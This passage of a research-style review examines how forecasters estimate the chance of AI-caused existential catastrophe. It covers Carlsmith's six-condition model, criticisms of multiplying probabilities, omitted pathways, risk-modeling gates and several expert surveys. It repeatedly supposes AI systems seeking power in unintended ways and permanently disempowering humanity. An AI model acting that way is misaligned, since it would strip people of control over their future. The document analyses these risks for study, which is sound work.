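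Most real disasters involve both events that must occur together and alternative causes. Suppose a disaster happens if A and B both occur, or if C occurs. If the three are independent and have chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, A and B have a 20% chance of occurring together, and the disaster has a 28% chance. Engineers call "A and B" and "C" the disaster's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause it. An analyst who correctly estimates the chance of "A and B" but omits C will put the disaster's chance at 20%, which is 8 percentage points too low.

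### One pathway with six conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built the best-known conjunctive model in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. The modeled outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Carlsmith gave each of six conditions a probability, assuming the earlier ones held, and so did Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report.

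| Condition | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look worth deploying | 40% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 90% |
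| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 30% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Lifland's total is

$$0.65 \times 0.90 \times 0.75 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.30$$

Lifland gave a higher figure, 35–40%, for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way, so the other pathways add 5 to 10 points to his forecast. Their combined probability may be higher than that, because some of them could happen in the same futures as the first pathway. If they are independent of it, their combined probability is 7% to 14%.

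Carlsmith left these pathways out on purpose. He told Lifland that the report's scope excluded some ways for the future to go badly, such as people misusing AI that does what they want. Leaving out a pathway counts as neglect only if the forecaster presents the estimate as the total risk, and Carlsmith presented his as the risk from one kind of catastrophe. Anyone who quotes his 5% or 10% as the total chance of an AI catastrophe neglects the other pathways.

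Omitted pathways account for the smaller part of this disagreement. Carlsmith's original total and Lifland's differ by 25 percentage points on the same pathway, mainly because Lifland gave much higher probabilities to the third and fifth conditions. Much of the criticism of conjunctive models is likewise that breaking a pathway into conditions makes people underestimate its probability, even if they have left nothing out.

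### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls one version of this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost anything can look improbable if someone divides it into enough stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities together. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination in 2016.

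One result can't show that 2% was wrong, but the method leaves out that surviving one stage should raise the estimated chance of surviving the next. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is still 50%. But a candidate who survives it is probably strong, so his chance at the second stage rises to 82%. His chance of surviving all six is 27%, about 17 times the figure from multiplying six even chances.

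This objection has less force against Carlsmith, because he asked for each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions held, and multiplying such probabilities is correct. But someone judging the fifth condition may mistakenly picture the world as it is today instead of one in which AI systems have already done enormous damage by seeking power.

Yudkowsky and others also think that people are reluctant to give any condition a very high probability because it feels overconfident. The pull towards 50% that Costello and Watts attribute to noise would have a similar effect. If six conditions each have a true chance of 95%, the catastrophe has a 74% chance. With *d* at 5%, people would estimate each condition at about 90.5% on average, and the combined estimate would fall to 55%. But when the conditions are unlikely, the same pull makes the combined estimate too high. Three conditions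 at 10% each have a combined chance of 0.1%, and the same noise would nearly triple the estimate. Critics who say that conjunctive models underestimate the risk are therefore assuming that most of the conditions are likely.

Carlsmith's fourth condition contains an implicit OR-gate, because it holds if any deployed system seeks power in a damaging way. Lifland accepted that this was technically fine but was also concerned that readers would imagine only one or a few systems and forget how many developers there might be. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. That chance is much lower if the developers use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together.

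Lifland suggested starting from good outcomes instead, as a board game player looks for positions that are nearly certain to win. One such position might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, with safe AI systems watching for dangerous ones. Carlsmith replied that this would bring in too many other questions, including misuse, mediocre futures and catastrophes unrelated to AI, but he agreed that the report could have placed more emphasis on reaching a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity. Lifland conceded that catastrophes unrelated to AI were out of scope, but still thought forecasters needed to know which states would be stable enough to avoid an obvious AI catastrophe.

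### Whether survival needs one success or many

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in 2022 and argued that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough for disaster. In his account, humanity survives only if researchers solve the technical problem of making AI safe, the organisation that builds it uses it well, and the wider world gives that organisation the time and opportunity to do so.

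The choice between the two designs can matter more than the probabilities. Given six independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, the risk of disaster is 1.6% if disaster requires all six and 98.4% if survival requires all six. A modeler can rewrite either kind of model as the other, since a disaster happens whenever survival doesn't, but must first decide whether one safeguard would be enough or all are necessary. Soares's list is also open to the multiple-stage objection, because giving moderate probabilities to a long list of things that must go right will make survival look improbable.

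*AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, uses the more hopeful structure, in which disaster happens only if every route to survival fails. It describes four routes: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us, we ban the research that would make it that powerful, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, and we can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of disaster is 6.25%.

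*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on their article, discusses the limits of "linear" models like this one. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give disaster a higher probability than one might first think, because of how the layers of protection are related. If the same commercial pressure would defeat a ban, discourage work on AI's goals and weaken oversight, several layers could fail together. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, and they either all fail or all hold, the chance of disaster is 50%.

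Partition dependence also makes equal probabilities an unreliable starting point. If each of the four layers has an even chance of preventing disaster, the probability of disaster is 6.25%, but if the five outcomes (disaster and four kinds of survival) are equally likely, it is 20%.

Grossi adds that two kinds of uncertainty affect every estimate of this risk. Option uncertainty is doubt about what an action would lead to, and state-space uncertainty is doubt about whether we have listed all the possible states of the world. State-space uncertainty includes the problem of omitted pathways, but omissions don't always make a forecast too low. If a list of four ways to survive leaves out a fifth, the forecast of catastrophe may be too high.

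### Many small harms

Carlsmith's model and the arguments about it mostly concern AI systems that take power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that the usual view, which treats an existential catastrophe as a sudden event on a huge scale, overlooks another causal pathway. She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis and the alternative the accumulative hypothesis. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken political and economic systems. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

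An analyst who looks for single causes that could destroy civilisation would miss collapses that result from several disruptions together. Suppose ten kinds of disruption are independent, each has a 20% chance of happening in some period, and any four together are enough for collapse. Each of the 210 possible combinations of four looks negligible, with a chance of only 0.16%, but the chance of a collapse is 12%. An analyst who adds up the chances of all 210 combinations would overestimate it at 34%, because a period with five disruptions contains five of these combinations and is counted five times.

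Kasirzadeh argues for taking this pathway seriously but doesn't estimate its probability. If one disruption makes the next more likely, as she expects, the risk is higher than if the disruptions were independent. The risk is lower if early harms lead people to strengthen their institutions, which they have more time to do when the danger is gradual. Her pathway also overlaps with Carlsmith's. A society weakened by years of smaller harms would be less able to stop an AI system from taking power, and a forecaster may already have included this effect when estimating the probability of Carlsmith's fifth condition. Adding a separate figure for gradual harm could then count some catastrophes twice.

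### Averaging over disagreement

Other critics think the published forecasts are too high. In 2022, an analyst who writes as Froolow entered an essay competition run by the Future Fund, a charity that wanted to know whether its estimates of AI risk were wrong. He argued that multiplying single best guesses hides how uncertain people are about each of Carlsmith's conditions. He collected many people's estimates, then generated a large set of artificial forecasts by repeatedly picking one estimate at random for each condition and multiplying them. About a third of these forecasts put the risk below 1%, and about 8% put it above 35%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%.

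The main objection is to using the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%. A bet shows why the difference matters. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning a game, and you are offered a bet that pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains you $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of the odds, you would put your chance at about 9% and turn the bet down.

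Froolow replied that there are good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds when combining forecasts from different people. He added that his main point was how widely the forecasts were spread, and that no single average could replace the whole distribution. One critic partly agreed about the geometric mean. He thought an analyst could use it to combine several people's estimates of one condition, but should use the arithmetic mean for the uncertainty that remained, because a bet depends on the arithmetic mean.

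The critic has the better argument about the headline figure. When the uncertainties about the conditions are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means. Uncertainty alone therefore can't lower the probability of catastrophe, and the drop from 9.65% to 1.6% comes entirely from the choice of average.

Picking each condition's estimate separately also ignores that forecasters who are pessimistic about one condition may be pessimistic about others. Suppose half of forecasters give two conditions 10% each and the other half give them 90% each. Mixing their answers at random gives an average risk of 25%, but keeping each person's answers together gives 41%. Even a perfect averaging method would leave the model with the same six conditions, so the result would still be the risk from one pathway.

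### Whether the numbers carry any information

A more basic objection is that nobody has grounds for any of these probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that a forecaster can justify an estimate in only a few ways. One is to use a reference class, a set of similar past events, as car insurers do, but extinction caused by AI resembles no past event. Another is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, but no such theory exists for technological progress or politics. Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

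They think a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because scoring can't detect forecasters who overestimate very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts for the other to have a 95% chance of getting a better Brier score, or a hundred million for a better logarithmic score.

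Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, detecting that difference with the Brier score would take about 80,000 forecasts, by a rough calculation. About 800 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Overestimation of rare events is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has hundreds of comparable questions about AI catastrophes, and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over.

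Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest reasons why the forecasts may be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that happens, so those who are unsure have a reason to choose the top of their range. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show how large the bias is. The argument about missing evidence also applies to a forecast of 0.01% as much as to one of 10%.

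Forecasters who add a residual category for unknown pathways have to guess its probability, because they cannot use a model to estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, or the risk if it is. But leaving the category out amounts to guessing that its probability is zero.

### Risk models with several pathways

Newer risk models often deal with narrower questions, such as how much damage criminals could do in a year with AI's help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defends putting numbers on such risks because a definite prediction can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and no increase follows, its builders know they have to revise it. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor for harms that happen every year, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

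The method, which Murray and colleagues tested mainly on cyberattacks, begins with a set of scenarios. For each one, the analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. They divide an attack into steps connected by three kinds of gate. An AND-gate covers steps that must all succeed, such as getting into a network and then installing malicious software. An OR-gate covers alternatives that an attacker can try one after another. A CHOICE gate covers mutually exclusive alternatives, such as stealing data over the internet or through an insider, if trying one would expose the attacker and prevent the other.

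Choosing the right gate prevents some overcounting. If two methods have success rates of 30% and 20%, an attacker who can try both independently succeeds 44% of the time, while one who has to choose succeeds at most 30% of the time. Murray and colleagues also warn against combining whole pathways that share a step. Suppose two routes both require a stolen password, which the attacker has a 50% chance of getting, and with the password each route independently works 40% of the time. Each route has a 20% chance of success overall. Treating the routes as independent gives a 36% chance that at least one works, but counting the shared password only once gives the correct figure of 32%.

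Experts supply the probabilities through the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first makes estimates alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately, and the analysts combine the revised estimates. During the discussion, an expert who has thought of an unusual pathway can tell the others. But the experts are estimating steps that the analysts have already chosen, so a scenario they left out may never come up.

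A pathway can be left out of a model at several points. In one example, attackers, targets and methods could be combined in 560 ways, and the analysts keep only a few, partly on the basis of past events. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this favours familiar scenarios over new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. They think this is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period.

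Analysts can also miss pathways when they divide a scenario into steps. An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers will get into a network can allow for methods she couldn't name. If analysts instead ask her about two specific methods, their model omits the others. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against splitting a step when choosing the parts would introduce more error than estimating the step as a whole.

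Their gates could include a "leak" term for causes outside the model, but they set it to zero for simplicity and say they don't claim to have covered every path. In a conjunctive model, a modest omission at every step can hide more than half of the risk. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the listed methods give each a 50% chance of success. The attack then succeeds 3.1% of the time. If unlisted methods have a 20% chance of completing any given step, each step's chance rises to 60% and the attack's to 7.8%.

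In a small test of expert review, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and only checked whether he could spot wrong numbers he was shown. A similar test could remove a step or a whole scenario and see whether reviewers notice. The fault-tree experiments suggest that they would do badly at this.

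### Lower bounds and missing connections

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and similarly conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because analysts can model only part of the possible harm. A lower bound can still help to compare safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe. The problem is worse for loss of control over AI than for cyberattacks, since analysts have no past cases of it to draw on when deciding what the scenarios should include.

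Analysts can safely call the result a lower bound only if they have reason to trust the estimates for the listed pathways. If experts overestimate the probability of each unlikely pathway, as people often do in experiments, the total can exceed the true risk even when the list is incomplete.

Most models also treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too, so the steps of an attack tend to become easier together. When every step must succeed, ignoring this makes the risk look too small. But five parameters have ten pairs that could be related, and ten parameters have 45, so modelling every connection quickly requires more evidence than anyone has. The workshop's participants favoured comparing several different models. This would show which assumptions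 matter most, though it wouldn't reveal a pathway missing from every model.

Some researchers are trying to find pathways more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a method from Wisakanto and colleagues in which analysts go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of affecting the world, and ask what harm could follow from each. Analysts also work backwards from possible harms to the features of the system that could cause them. Murray and colleagues think the method is systematic but may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

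Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published scenarios usually cover one kind of harm and often stop before the end of the causal chain. They note that for the worst accidents, industries such as aviation and nuclear power require firm guarantees about how a system will behave, as well as estimates of probability. A guarantee that ruled out an outcome would cover even the pathways nobody had thought of. But nobody can yet give one for current AI, because its developers don't design its internal workings piece by piece and can't fully explain them.

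### Separating the storytellers from the insurers

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one group should imagine catastrophes and insurance underwriters should then estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. In each round, the first group writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe from the third category, which moves it to the second. After the underwriters make their estimate, an agency adds the result to its running total.

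Their model gives a formula for what an analyst misses by relying on history. If a catastrophe happens at an average rate of λ per year and causes an average loss of ξ, and the analyst has a probability π of allowing for it anyway, the error in the expected annual loss is

$$(\pi - 1)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, and the analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it, the estimate of expected annual losses will be too low by $700 million on average.

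Having different people write the scenarios and estimate their probability should also help with overcounting. People who have just written a frightening story may find it hard to judge calmly, whereas experienced underwriters can give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues admit that this depends on the underwriters. If the underwriters share the writers' anxiety, the process could inflate the estimate and lead a government to ban something that is safe enough.

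The proposal calls for rich, detailed scenarios, which may lead to overestimates, since Tetlock's experts raised their probabilities most when the scenarios had more detail. Even small overestimates would add up over many scenarios. The example that inspired the proposal doesn't settle whether this would happen. In a US government survey, insurers had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, but not how likely it was. A bomb at that exact place and time has almost no chance of happening, so the insurers would also have to decide how many similar attacks the scenario represents.

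Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the running total excludes catastrophes nobody has imagined, so this is a limit of scope. They also recognise that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is missing, as the people who saw the pruned car tree did. Someone relying only on history might at least suspect that the unknown part is large.

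## What surveys of AI risk show about omitted pathways

Researchers could test forecasts of AI catastrophe for omitted pathways by randomly splitting a panel in two. One half would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by any pathway, and the other half would estimate the chance of each pathway separately. None of the surveys discussed here used this design. They compare different wordings, groups or lists, so their evidence is indirect.

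### A narrower question with a higher answer

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has come closest to a direct test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause such an outcome. The median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the one about control, the same as in the 2022 survey.

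This is the wrong way round, because every catastrophe from loss of control is also a catastrophe from AI, and the general question covers misuse and other pathways as well. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the general question should still have drawn the higher answers. Perhaps the people asked the general question didn't think of loss of control, in which case 5% was too low. Or perhaps naming a vivid pathway led people to give it a higher probability than they really believed, as extra detail did in the problem about Linda the bank teller.

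The difference is also smaller than it looks. Many people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. DailyAI quotes a summary by AI Impacts, in which the share of researchers giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across four questions. A median of 10% requires at least half of the answers to be that high, so the 51.4% must belong to the question about control. The share for the general question was therefore between 37.8% and 50%. If it was near 50%, the difference could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts described the answers to its four questions as consistent.

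AI Impacts published a new edition of its survey in September 2026, based on answers researchers gave in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question had risen to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. The 1,489 answers to all three wordings of the question averaged 18.2%, so answers to the other two wordings must together have averaged about 18%. Answers to the question about control could have been much higher than that only if answers to the third wording were much lower.

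Researchers may by then have heard so much about loss of control that they thought of it without a prompt. But they also expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2042, five years sooner than in the previous survey, and that alone could have raised their estimates. Across the three wordings, 51% of the answers were at least 10%, so a small change in the answers could again have made the median jump. Researchers disagree with each other by much more than any effect of wording. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

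More of these researchers worry about false information than about loss of control. When they considered scenarios for the next 30 years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Concern isn't the same as probability, and false information may worry people without threatening extinction. Still, these answers make it more plausible that some researchers answered the general question without thinking of loss of control.

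Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general question and had each choose the most likely cause from four categories. Almost all chose loss of control. The models learned from what people have written about AI, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about the risk. A model's choice also doesn't show how much probability it gave to the other three categories.

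### AI compared with every other cause

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey of its expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts forecast the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. They gave one forecast for catastrophes from any cause and another for those directly caused by AI. They made each forecast twice, once assuming that AI progresses rapidly, matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and once assuming that it progresses slowly.

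With rapid progress, the experts' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. The institute divided each expert's estimate for AI by their estimate for any cause, and the median share for AI was 67%. With slow progress, the median estimate for AI was 2%, and AI's share was roughly 30%.

In their written explanations, experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every pathway to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were substantial risks by themselves. The medians fit the second view better. With slow progress, AI accounts for 2 percentage points, or about 30%, of a total risk near 7%. That leaves about 5 points that don't come from AI, roughly the same as with rapid progress. If AI were entering every pathway, faster progress should have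 reduced the part without AI. This comparison is rough because medians from separate questions don't combine like one person's answers.

Some of the disagreement may be about labels. Suppose a nuclear war starts because an AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. One expert could count this as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear one, even if they agree about its probability. The first would attribute a larger share of the total risk to AI, even though the second hadn't omitted this pathway.

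The panel's answers can't show subadditivity, because the institute asked experts for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause and from AI, but not from causes other than AI. An expert's two answers are consistent as long as the figure for AI isn't higher than the total.

The experts also considered a much smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. A high forecast is unsurprising when there are so many ways to reach such a low threshold. The public's forecast may be lower because people thought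 of fewer of these ways, but Portfolio notes that the public also predicted less progress than the experts did on 71% of the panel's forecasts.

### Twenty-four risks in five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), comes much closer to listing pathways. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk for the following five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Even with practical safety measures, they gave all 24 more than a 5% chance.

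If the 24 risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe would be at least

$$1 - (0.90)^{18}(0.95)^{6} = 0.89$$

But the total would be much lower if most of these chances refer to the same catastrophes. It can't be lower than the chance of the most likely risk, which is "dangerous capabilities" (abilities such as deception or weapons design) at 21.5%. The experts' answers are therefore compatible with any total from 21.5% to near certainty.

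A shared cause could put the total well inside that range. Suppose AI development has a 15% chance of going badly in general. If it does, each of the 18 larger risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, each has a chance of about 3%. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe among the 18 is about 50%, compared with 85% if they were independent.

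Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics", which the experts gave 16.6%, means that developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems. This is mainly an early step on several other pathways, so a catastrophe that began with a race could count towards three of the 24 figures.

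The answer format may also have raised the figures. Experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so an equal split would give each level 20%. If an expert's answer was a quarter equal split and three quarters actual belief, they would report a 5% chance of catastrophe for a risk they thought couldn't cause one. This alone could explain why even the smallest figures were about 5%. But it wouldn't explain most of the total. Correcting for the same effect lowers a reported 10% to 6.7%. Eighteen independent risks of that size would still have a 71% chance of producing a catastrophe, even if the other six had none.

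The Delphi study asked experts about a list of risks, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel judged the risk as a whole. The institute's experts gave a 25% chance that their smaller disaster would happen by 2031. If that figure assumes the disaster happens at some point by 2050, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of a disaster from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. We would expect these results if lists inflate forecasts, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that they do.

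| | Institute's smaller disaster | Institute's catastrophe | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | The death of more than 10% of people within five years | More than 1 million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or comparable harm to society |
| Period | To the end of 2050 | To 2100 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Type of average | Median | Median | Mean |
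| Result | 62% | 10% with rapid AI progress | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

The Delphi experts could count the collapse of democracy, or losses that build up over years through inequality or environmental damage, as a catastrophe, while the institute asked about an event. A few very high answers can also raise a mean far above the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for AI Impacts' general question in 2023, so the choice of average alone can triple a result. The panels also had different members and answered about half a year apart.

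The Delphi experts didn't share a leading hypothesis. Each chose three main concerns, and only 26.8% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Power centralisation was chosen by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%. A forecast that averages the estimates of such a group will reflect several pathways even if each member thinks mainly about one.

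### How much forecasters leave for other causes

In a 2021 survey, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers invited assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. They divided the probability of how it had happened among five scenarios and a residual category, "other scenarios". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for the residual category, which also had the highest mean, at 25%.

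These researchers gave the residual category more than the 17% it would have received from an equal split among six entries, so they clearly didn't ignore causes outside the list. This may be partly because the question had them reason from an effect to its cause, which leads people to consider other causes more readily. But we can't tell whether they gave the category enough, because the 2021 survey, unlike the car experiment, had no second group with a longer list. Most of the other scenarios that respondents described were ones nobody had written about publicly.

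Most respondents must have spread their probability over several scenarios, although every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. If respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of one entry, their answers for each entry would have differed from the mean by about 28 percentage points on average. The actual average differences were between 9 and 18 points.

Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. By that estimate, a forecast that covers only takeover omits about half of the risk. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' question about loss of control drew answers twice as high as its general question did, whereas the 2021 estimate implies they should have been about half as high. The 2021 respondents, however, were using a broader definition of catastrophe, which included futures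 in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it permanently falls far short of its potential.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows forecasts for separate causes to be compared with forecasts for the total. According to Hadshar, 169 people (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) made forecasts between June and October. They worked in teams and could revise their answers after discussion.

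| Chance by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear war was roughly a tenth as likely as extinction by AI, and extinction by natural disasters such as asteroids roughly a tenth as likely as extinction by nuclear war. Their estimates for these three causes add up to less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from all causes. This is the reverse of subadditivity, because the total is greater than the sum of the listed parts. Some of the difference may come from pandemics, which forecasters judged in a separate survey, and some from causes that nobody named.

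The gap between the total risk and the sum of the risks from separate causes may also come from using medians. If three forecasters each put the chance of extinction at 3%, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to a pandemic, the median for each cause is zero while the median total is 3%. A fair test would compare each forecaster's total with the sum of that forecaster's estimates for the separate causes.

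A follow-up survey after the tournament provides another check on consistency. The 78 superforecasters who took part had given AI a median 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They raised their forecast of extinction from any cause to 1% on the assumption that someone develops artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) by 2070. If AI accounts for all of that 1%, then by the law of total probability the two figures are consistent only if such AI has at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070. If AI accounts for half of it, the limit is 45%. Anyone who thought such AI was likelier than the limit allows was leaving some of its risk out of the 0.225%.

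### Formats that change very small probabilities

How a survey asks for a small probability can change the answer enormously. When the tournament's researchers also surveyed the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, a 750,000-fold difference. The versions differed in whether people answered with percentages or odds, and in the example probabilities they saw, so either change could be responsible.

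Noise of the kind Costello and Watts describe can't explain this, because with *d* at even 1%, nobody's average could fall to 1 in 15 million. A better explanation is that many people believe only vaguely that extinction is very unlikely, and the scale they are given influences the number they choose. On a percentage scale, 1% may feel like the smallest reasonable answer. Someone who gave 1% to each of 24 independent pathways would imply a 21% overall chance of extinction, even if they only meant "hardly any chance" each time.

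Experienced forecasters may be less suggestible than the public, but the tournament's background material also gave them cues. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The median expert gave extinction a 3% chance, which is close to 5%, though this could be a coincidence.

The survey at the Harvard event shows why formats are hard to compare across studies. The audience answered AI Impacts' general question by choosing a range, whereas AI Impacts had let researchers write any number. The audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, far above the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the ranges as one possible reason for the gap, along with changed wording, more than two years of AI progress, and an audience that had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

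### Why one group said 20% and another 0.12%

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* compares 11 experts who were concerned about AI risk with 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together in April and May 2023, and they spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, down from 25%. The median sceptic put it at 0.12%, up from 0.10%.

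Omitted pathways could explain this gap alone only if the sceptics had overlooked pathways with a combined chance of nearly 20%, which is almost all of the danger that the concerned group saw. That is hard to believe, because the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. If the sceptics had forgotten some pathways, hearing about them should have raised their forecasts by more than 0.02 points.

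Different views of the same pathway can easily produce such a gap. The institute identifies four main disagreements: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Suppose each becomes a condition for catastrophe, as in Carlsmith's model. Someone who gives each condition a 67% probability gets a 20% chance of catastrophe, and someone who gives each 18.6% gets 0.12%. The forecasts differ by a factor of 167, although the probabilities for each condition differ by a factor of less than four.

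The questions that mattered most to each group fit this explanation and concern different steps along the same causal pathway. The concerned participants would change their minds mainly in response to news about alignment, which bears on whether AI will have dangerous goals. The sceptics would respond more to new lethal technologies, which bear on whether AI could kill everyone, and to demonstrations of AI seeking power.

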